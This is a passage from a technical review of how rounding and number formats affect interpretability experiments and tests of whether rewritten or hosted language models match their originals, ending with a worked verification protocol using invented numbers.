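At 7 bits, the model predicted text better than before, but nearly a fifth of its features had degraded. Average performance is therefore poor evidence that the inside of a network is unchanged. At 6 bits, only 5% of the features in the lowest quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 92% in the highest quarter.

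These results are reassuring about folding, where the rounding is milder. Duan's 8-bit scheme can move a weight by up to 0.39% of the largest weight in its group. Storing a weight in BF16 moves it by at most 0.39% of its own size, which is never a larger amount. Since 99.1% of features survived at 8 bits, a folded BF16 copy should keep nearly all of them, though this still needs a direct test.

Details that depend on exact equality are the most likely to be artefacts. *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models* (2026) studies models that pass their activations through the same layers many times. In BF16, the gap between candidate answers sometimes stayed exactly constant between passes. These plateaus disappeared in FP32, while the broader pattern remained, so an explanation of the model that relied on the plateaus would have described an effect of BF16.

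A summary can also be too coarse to detect damage. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) reports that rounding to 4 or 8 bits hardly changed the number of neurons that never activate. But that number could stay the same even if rounding changed which neurons those were.

### Exact agreement on a single input

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, constructs a much simpler equivalent of a language model that works for only one input. For a given prompt, Golden freezes the normalization divisors, the attention weights and the nonlinear part of each activation function at the values they take on that prompt. What remains is linear, so the final vector is a sum of one matrix per token, each multiplied by that token's embedding:

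y = Σ J_i x_i.

The method doesn't change the model's weights or outputs. Golden tested it on models including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. The FP64 result comes from the revised version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, which measures the error slightly differently.

| Format | Relative reconstruction error | Multiple of unit roundoff |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 | about 10⁻³ | 2 |
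| FP32 | about 10⁻⁶ | 17 |
| FP64 | about 10⁻¹⁴ | 90 |

The error shrinks with the unit roundoff, as expected if the algebra is exact and rounding causes the error. The ordinary matrix of derivatives doesn't reproduce the output. For example, the derivative of f(x) = x · x at x = 3 is 6, and multiplying it by the input gives 18 instead of 9. Freezing one of the two factors at 3 gives a slope of 3, which reproduces the output because 3 × 3 = 9.

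Fourteen matching digits are still weak evidence for an explanation, because many linear maps agree at a single point. If x changes to 3.1, the frozen version predicts 9.3, while the true value is 9.61. The ordinary derivative predicts a rise of 0.6, to 9.6. So although the frozen version reproduces the original output exactly, it predicts the effect of changing the input less accurately than the derivative does.

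The result also depends on what is frozen. Gated feedforward blocks multiply two numbers that both depend on the input, say 2 and 3. Freezing either one attributes the output of 6 to the other. Golden freezes the nonlinear factor, which is a natural choice, but reconstruction error is not a reason to prefer it, because freezing the other factor can reproduce the output just as well.

Golden decodes the strongest singular vectors of these matrices into words. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", they give plausible continuations such as "most" and "first". Golden also used the matrices of individual layers to insert concepts into unrelated text. A successful insertion is stronger evidence for the explanation than the reconstruction is.

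### Removing LayerNorm makes a different model

Folding leaves LayerNorm's division in place. To remove it, Baroni and colleagues replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm of GPT-2 with a fixed average. Making this change everywhere at once ruined the model, so they removed one LayerNorm at a time and trained the model further after each step.

The result is a new model, whose loss on a filtered set of texts was between 0.025 nats (GPT-2 XL) and 0.096 nats (GPT-2 Medium) higher than the original's. Running the new model in FP64 wouldn't close that gap. On an unfiltered set, the XL version's mean loss rose to 130 because it was extremely overconfident on a few sequences, although its median loss was close to the original's.

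Removing LayerNorm makes direct logit attribution exact because it removes the division by a value that depends on the input. In GPT-2 small, the error fell from 49% to 0%. Attribution patching didn't improve, so LayerNorm was probably not the main source of its errors.

The LayerNorm-free model differed internally from the original more than the small rise in loss suggests. In GPT-2 Medium, the first token's vector normally grows to a length of about 3,600, but in the new model it stayed between about 300 and 500. Three neurons in the original's last layer regulate how confident its predictions are, and removing any of them raises the loss. The same neurons had no effect in the new model, which was also more confident overall. Someone studying only the new model would wrongly conclude that GPT-2 Medium has no working confidence neurons. Baroni and colleagues advise caution in using the new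 models as stand-ins for the originals, because "similarity is not exact".

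## What tolerance shows that two networks are the same model

PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026) notes that mathematically identical calculations may not give identical bits in PyTorch, the library behind most interpretability tools. Researchers comparing a rewritten network with its original therefore have to allow some difference. Engineers who move models to new chips face the same problem, as do customers checking which model a cloud provider is running. Their standards vary widely, and a network whose logits were off by 30% would pass at least one of them.

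### The usual test for closeness

Most numerical tests check whether

|a − b| ≤ atol + rtol · |b|,

where a is the new value, b is the reference value, atol is an absolute tolerance and rtol is a relative one. The function described in PyTorch's *torch.testing* applies this to every pair of numbers in two arrays, and a single failure fails the whole comparison. Without atol, a reference value of zero would allow no error at all. With the FP32 defaults, atol is the larger of the two terms for values below about 7.7.

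drisspg (2025), a blogger who uses the function often, compared the default relative tolerances with the largest error that one rounding can cause.

| Format | Default rtol | Default atol | rtol as a multiple of unit roundoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ | 900 million |
| FP32 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 22 |
| FP16 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | 2 |
| BF16 | 1.6 × 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ | 4 |

The multiples follow no pattern, and drisspg searched for a derivation of the defaults without finding one.

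These defaults don't suit logits. A logit is a sum of many terms that partly cancel, so its rounding error depends on the size of the terms and doesn't shrink when the total is small. If a correct BF16 network has errors of about 0.05 in its logits, a logit of 20 passes with a tolerance of 0.32, but a logit of 0.5 fails because its tolerance is only 0.008.

People therefore often use one absolute threshold for all the logits, but how strict it is depends on the size of the model's logits. Neighbouring FP32 numbers between 16 and 32 are about 0.000002 apart, so a threshold of 0.0001 allows a difference of about 50 steps. Between 1,024 and 2,048 they are about 0.00012 apart, so a difference of even one step fails. Pythia-70M has logits near 1,000, just below this range.

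An absolute threshold is still the right way to check whether the predictions changed. An error of 0.1 in the difference between two logits changes the odds between their tokens by about 10%, whether the logits are near 5 or near 500. But an absolute threshold is a poor way to detect bugs, because a correct network's rounding error grows with the size of its logits.

Adding a constant to every logit changes the error that a relative tolerance allows, even though the predictions stay the same. Adding 100, for example, raises the error the BF16 default allows in a logit of 3 from 0.05 to 1.65. Subtracting the mean logit at each position from each network's logits before comparing them avoids this.

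### TransformerLens' thresholds and pass marks

TransformerLens publishes the differences its maintainers usually see between Hugging Face's logits and those from its own wrapper around the same code. Plain attention is the routine that stores the attention weights, and it runs more slowly than fused attention.

| Set-up | Largest difference in any logit |
|---|---|
| FP32, plain attention | Typically under 5 × 10⁻⁵, suspicious from 10⁻⁴ |
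| FP32, fused attention | Under 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| BF16, plain attention | Under 10⁻² |

These limits apply to unprocessed weights, because contributors switch off folding and centring before comparing the networks. Both networks then run nearly the same program on the same numbers. Folding changes the intermediate values that get rounded, so a folded network could exceed these limits even if it contains no mistakes.

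The BF16 limit is especially strict. BF16 numbers between 2 and 4 are 0.016 apart, so if the program stores its logits in BF16, a difference below 0.01 means that every logit of 2 or more matches exactly. A wrapper can meet this limit, but a folded copy probably can't, since changing the batch shape alone has moved BF16 answer scores by a median of 0.25.

According to Larson, version 3.0 of the library also came with a verification suite, whose results are used in the library's public list of supported models. The phases below come from TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.benchmarks.main_benchmark module*, and the pass marks come from TransformerLens' *Contributing*.

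| Phase | What it compares | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The wrapper and Hugging Face, original weights | 100% |
| 2 | The wrapper and the older TransformerLens code, unprocessed weights | 75%, and the logits and loss must match |
| 3 | The same two programs, processed weights | 75%, and the logits and loss must match |
| 4 | Quality of generated text, scored by GPT-2 | 50%, advisory only |
| 5 and 6 | Processing flags one at a time, then combined | Optional |
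| 7 and 8 | Image and audio models | 75% |

The percentages are scores over a set of tests, so a 75% pass mark doesn't mean that a quarter of the logits may be wrong.

Phase 3 of the TransformerLens benchmark suite is the main test of an equivalent rewriting. According to the *transformer_lens.benchmarks.utils module*, the suite saves Hugging Face's FP32 logits and loss in phase 1 and uses them as the reference in phase 3. This design is sound because comparing two rewritten copies with each other would miss any mistake they shared. But the suite converts the model to FP32 for the comparison, even if a user loads it in BF16. Passing phase 3 is therefore good evidence that the folding code is correct, but the test doesn't measure how accurately the folded network runs in BF16.

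TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Creation Guide* recommends that contributors test up to five of the smallest versions of each design, preferably with no more than 7 billion parameters. Testing several sizes can reveal errors that depend on scale, but rounding in a much larger version would need to be measured separately.

The tolerances for internal values vary too. TransformerLens' `transformer_lens.benchmarks.component_benchmark` module defaults to 10⁻⁴ for both atol and rtol, while the function that compares stored activations defaults to an atol of 10⁻⁵ and an rtol of zero. FP32 numbers above 128 are at least 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ apart, so an activation that large passes the second test only if it matches exactly. Massive outliers in the residual stream could fail it through rounding alone.

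### The FP64 test

A small difference between the two networks can come from rounding or from a bug, and its size alone isn't enough to tell which. TransformerLens recommends running both networks again in FP64. A difference caused by rounding should then shrink by a factor of about 2²⁹, or roughly 500 million, while one caused by a bug stays about the same.

The test can find bugs that the thresholds above miss. Suppose someone sets a normalization's ε to 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻⁵, and the variance of the input is 1. The normalized vector changes by 0.00045%, which moves a logit of 6 by about 0.00003. In FP32 this difference is under the usual threshold of 0.00005 and looks like rounding. In FP64 the difference is still 0.00003, far more than the 10⁻¹³ or so that rounding should leave.

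The test works on a rewritten network only if the researcher repeats the rewriting in FP64, starting from the published weights. Converting an already folded BF16 copy to FP64 doesn't remove the rounding error from storing the folded weights in BF16, so the test wrongly indicates a bug.

The drop can also stop partway, because some model code converts the softmax or a normalization to FP32 regardless of the format the user has chosen, and that step keeps its FP32 error. If the difference falls only a hundredfold, a forced conversion is a likely explanation, and the researcher should check for one before looking for a mistake in the algebra.

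When the original weights match and the processed ones don't, TransformerLens advises switching the processing flags on one at a time to find which one causes the mismatch. The comparison should use log-probabilities, because centring the unembedding deliberately shifts the logits, which would otherwise look like a bug.

Passing the FP64 test means that the algebra and the code are right for the inputs tested, but the rewritten network may still be inaccurate in the format the researcher will use. For example, a change of basis with a condition number of one million has a worst-case relative error of about 10⁻¹⁰ in FP64, so it passes. In FP32 the worst case is 6%, and in BF16 the result may have no correct digits.

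Whether a test catches a bug also depends on the inputs. A missing softcap hardly changes small logits. A mistake in how a model limits attention to recent tokens has no effect until the prompt is longer than that limit, so a test on a five-token prompt would miss it in any number format.

### Using the original's own error as the yardstick

To judge the BF16 run, a researcher needs to know how much error BF16 causes in the original. AWS Neuron's *Deep dive* builds this into a ratio. AWS Neuron is Amazon's software for running models on its own AI chips, and the guide describes how an AI agent checks a model that someone has moved there from Hugging Face. Applied to a rewritten network, the ratio is

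R = ‖rewritten in BF16 − original in FP32‖ / ‖original in BF16 − original in FP32‖,

with a tiny constant added to the denominator to prevent division by zero. The top measures the error of the new network and the bottom measures the error that BF16 causes anyway. AWS Neuron accepts a ratio below 1.2, treats 1.2 to 3 as a possible bug and 3 to 10 as a likely one, and attributes values far above 10 to a missing or wrong formula.

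Using R has a clear advantage over comparing the two BF16 networks directly. If each has an independent error of 0.10, they differ by about 0.14, which looks like a loss of accuracy. R is 1 in this case, which correctly shows that neither network is worse.

AWS Neuron also flags ratios below 1, because they suggest that the new code uses more precision than the original. For a rewritten network, a low ratio can simply mean that the rewrite reduced rounding error, as when centring removes a large mean from the residual stream.

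A single ratio for a whole vector can miss a serious error in one entry. Suppose a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, and each logit has a typical BF16 error of 0.05. The length of the error vector is about 11.2. If the rewritten network has the same errors plus an error of 5 in one logit, the length rises to 12.2, and the ratio R is only 1.1. The rewritten network passes, although an error of 5 could easily change the predicted token.

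For models that run on vLLM, AWS Neuron uses a different test that would catch this. It compares the distributions of the two sets of errors and requires the new model's largest error to be less than five times the original's. In the example, the original's largest error would be about 0.2, so the ratio would be over 20.

### Cosine similarity and KL divergence

Other measures compare the two sets of logits, or the probabilities they produce. Modular's *Logit comparison*, written for engineers who add models to the company's MAX inference software, recommends three of them: the mean absolute error, the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) and the KL divergence,

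KL(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ),

where P and Q are the reference's probabilities and the new network's.

The thresholds are easier to judge when converted to errors in the logits. If two vectors have the same length and a cosine similarity of c, they differ by √(2 − 2c) times that length. For small errors, the KL divergence is about half the variance of the logit errors, with each token weighted by its probability.

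| Standard | Pass mark | An error that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Neuron, cosine similarity | At least 0.95 at 95% of positions | 32% of the length of the logit vector |
| Modular, cosine distance | At most 0.001 | 4.5% of the length |
| Modular, largest KL divergence | At most 0.01 | Typical logit errors of 0.14 |
| AWS Neuron, most probable token | The same at over half of positions | A different token at almost half |

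The last threshold is very lenient. Changing the batch size in BF16 changes the top token at roughly 3 to 13 positions per thousand, so a folded copy that changed it at 400 per thousand would almost certainly contain a bug. However, AWS Neuron also requires a model to pass other tests, including one that allows a drop of no more than two percentage points on standard benchmarks.

Cosine similarity can also be misleading in ways that no threshold fixes. Doubling every logit gives a vector whose cosine similarity to the original is 1, but it changes the probabilities. Logits of 2 and 0 give the first token a probability of 88%, while logits of 4 and 0 give it 98%. Adding the same number to every logit is worse, because it can hide a disagreement about which token is more likely. The logit vectors (3, 0) and (0, 3) give different tokens the higher probability, and their cosine similarity is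 0. Adding 100 to every logit changes neither network's predictions, but it reduces the cosine distance to 0.0004, which passes Modular's test.

KL divergence ignores an offset shared by all the logits, and for most purposes it's the better of the two measures. Modular suggests looking at both its average and its maximum over positions. A high maximum with a low average points to one bad position, which a changed expert in a mixture-of-experts model could cause. If both are high, the difference is probably systematic.

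KL divergence is insensitive to changes in the probabilities of unlikely tokens. If a token's probability rises from 0.01% to 0.027%, its logit has risen by 1 relative to the others, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00007. This matters when studying why a model produces a particular harmful word on rare occasions.

Engineers often set these thresholds by measurement. AWS Neuron calibrates its KL limit on trusted ports. A user in the Modular forum thread *Model Correctness Check* describes a similar practice, in which developers add a margin of perhaps 20–30% to the difference they observe. The user points out that this guards against a model getting worse over time, but asks how anyone would know that a new model was correct to begin with. If the first version had a bug, the tolerance would allow for the error it caused.

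### Statistical tests on generated text

Customers of a cloud service usually can't see full logits or weights. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, test whether a service is running the model it advertises by comparing samples of text. For each pair of completions to the same prompt, they count the positions where the tokens match. If the two models are the same, completions from different models should match as often as completions from one model. The test statistic is

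average matches within P + average matches within Q − 2 × average matches between P and Q.

With 25 prompts, 10 completions per prompt and 50 tokens per completion, the test detected compressed and watermarked models with a median power of 77.4%. It was much weaker at distinguishing FP16 from full precision. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models and found that 11 differed from Meta's published weights.

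In that audit, a service passed if its text was consistent with either the full-precision model or the FP16 one. Gao and colleagues thus treated two numerically different networks as the same model, which is reasonable for customers who only use the text.

Passing the test is weak evidence that a rewritten network is equivalent to the original. The null hypothesis is that the models are the same, so a researcher who collects very few samples will nearly always get a pass. To support a claim of equivalence, they would need to choose a tolerance and show with high confidence that the distance between the models is below it.

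Even a distance of exactly zero doesn't prove that two models are equal, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose one model outputs "A A" or "B B" with equal probability, and another outputs "A B" or "B A" with equal probability. At each position, each model outputs A half the time, so two samples match at the same number of positions on average whether they come from the same model or from different ones. The statistic is therefore zero, even though the two models never output the same text.

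*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) removes most of the randomness instead. Many programs sample a token by adding random noise to each logit and picking the token with the highest total. If the person checking the service knows the random seed, they can add the same noise to their own logits and should nearly always get the same token. When the tokens differ, the score is the gap between the checker's highest total and the checker's total for the service's token. In the paper's tests, over 98% of tokens matched.

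The threshold comes from running the correct model on different GPUs and with different software, which gives the range of harmless differences. A service fails only if its average score lies outside that range. The test reliably detected 4-bit weights within 300 tokens. Detecting 8-bit storage of the keys and values took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

The range depends on which set-ups count as correct. Hugging Face's code and vLLM both ran the original weights of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in BF16, yet the largest differences between them were about as large as those from storing keys and values in 8 bits. Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face runs out of their main analysis and argue that users must decide whether such a difference is acceptable. A researcher who folded this model and ran the original and folded copies with the same code might well see a smaller difference.

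Equal average loss is poor evidence that two networks are the same. In one experiment, researchers adjusted the sampling temperature of a compressed Llama model until its average cross-entropy matched the original's. A test based on cross-entropy then did little better than chance at detecting the change, while the researchers' own test still detected it. TransformerLens is therefore right to require matching logits as well as matching loss.

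### Checking single operations, and formal proofs

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) checks a network one operation at a time. Each operation has two limits on its error, a worst-case bound from the rules of rounding and a threshold measured on several types of GPU. For transformers, the measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the worst-case bounds.

They then attacked the check by adding small errors that stayed within the limits but were designed to change the final answer. Up to 2.4% of attempts succeeded on Qwen3-8B when only the worst-case bounds were enforced, and none succeeded against the measured thresholds. The risk for a folded network is presumably lower, because ordinary rounding errors aren't designed to change the answer, but the attacks show that the output can be wrong even when every operation is within its worst-case bound.

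Yao and colleagues don't add up the bounds across the network, because the total would be far too loose. They instead narrow a disagreement between two runs down to one operation and check that operation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) points out that this approach has no theorem for combining arbitrary local tolerances across a transformer. AWS Neuron's guide has a separate diagnosis for models that fail when assembled even though each part passes.

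The approach also needs adjustment for rewritten networks, because their operations don't correspond one to one with the original's. A folded network, for example, has no multiplication by the gain. A researcher can still compare points that both networks share, such as the residual stream after each block, after undoing any rotation or centring.

Agreement on any number of sampled inputs gives no guarantee about the worst case. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for such guarantees in 151 tiny transformers. Each takes four numbers between 0 and 63 and outputs the largest. There are only 16.8 million possible inputs, so they ran every one and found an average accuracy of 99.92%. A second proof used the network's structure to guarantee 95.3% accuracy with about four million times fewer operations. Proofs that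 used even fewer operations guaranteed 70% or less.

Gross and colleagues handle the difference between floating-point and real numbers in a part of the proof outside the main theorems. This is sensible because a theorem about the exact function also holds for the program on any input where the right answer leads by more than twice the largest rounding error.

That error is hard to bound for a larger network. Gross and colleagues found that when they couldn't explain part of a network, they had to assume that its noise combined in the worst possible way, and the bound soon guaranteed nothing. Budzinskiy and colleagues' rounding bound for GPT-2 XL failed for much the same reason. For a network as small as the ones in this study, a researcher could run the original and the rewritten copy on every input instead of deriving a bound.

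### A worked protocol

No published standard covers the whole question for interpretability. The following protocol is a synthesis of the methods above, with invented numbers.

Suppose a researcher folds the RMSNorm gains into the weights of a dense language model published in BF16, and stores the folded weights in BF16 too. In the folded copy, they replace one attention head's output with its average over many prompts. This reduces the correct answer's lead over a particular wrong answer by an average of 0.30 across 200 prompts. They want to claim that the head has the same effect in the published model.

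The researcher first measures the original network's noise floor by running it in BF16 on 500 passages of 256 tokens, once with a batch size of 1 and once with a batch size of 32. In each run, the researcher subtracts the mean logit at each position. Between the two runs, each logit typically differs by 0.04, and the top token differs at 8 of every 1,000 positions. An FP32 run of the original differs from the batch-size-32 BF16 run by 0.05.

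The researcher folds the published weights again, entirely in FP64, and runs both networks on some of the passages, plus a few as long as the longest prompt in the experiment. The largest difference falls from 6 × 10⁻⁵ in FP32 to 2 × 10⁻¹³ in FP64, a factor of about 300 million, so the algebra and the code are very probably right. If it had stayed at 6 × 10⁻⁵, the researcher would need to find the bug before going further.

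**3. Compare at working precision on fixed text.** The researcher runs the BF16 folded copy on the same 500 passages, with the same code and in batches of 32. Its logits typically differ from the original's FP32 logits by 0.056, so R is 0.056 / 0.05, or about 1.1, which is within AWS Neuron's limit of 1.2. The researcher also checks that the largest single error is no more than a few times the original's largest. If R had been 1.8, the researcher would first have tried storing the folded weights in FP32.

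**4. Margins.** The folded copy and the original have different top tokens at 9 positions per thousand, close to the 8 caused by changing the batch size. At all of these positions, the original's top token led the runner-up by less than 0.4, as expected from rounding. Even a single change at a position with a lead of 3 would need an explanation other than rounding.

Of the 200 prompts in the experiment, 12 have leads below 0.4, and the researcher reruns those in FP32. Chu and colleagues use the same idea to make text generation reproducible. Their system recalculates a token only when the lead is small, so it checked 18.56% of steps on Llama-3.1-8B and 15.05% on Qwen2.5-14B. In a mixture-of-experts model, the researcher would check the routers' margins first.

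**5. Compare the effect with its error.** The researcher repeats the experiment on the original weights, with the same prompts and batches, and subtracts one network's effect from the other's for each prompt. The logit errors from step 3 can't be used here because shared errors cancel when each effect is computed. The differences have a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.08. With 200 prompts, the standard error of the mean is 0.08 / √200, or about 0.006, so the rewriting probably changes the average effect by no more than about 0.02. The claimed effect of 0.30 is about 15 times as large, so the researcher can reasonably attribute it to the published model.

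The same error limits the researcher's other claims. The two networks' effects can differ by about 0.17 on any single prompt, so the error could account for an effect of 0.1 on one prompt. If a second head has an average effect of 0.015 in the folded copy, the rewriting alone could account for it, even though the network passed the first four steps. The researcher should measure that head again with both networks in FP32, or leave it out.
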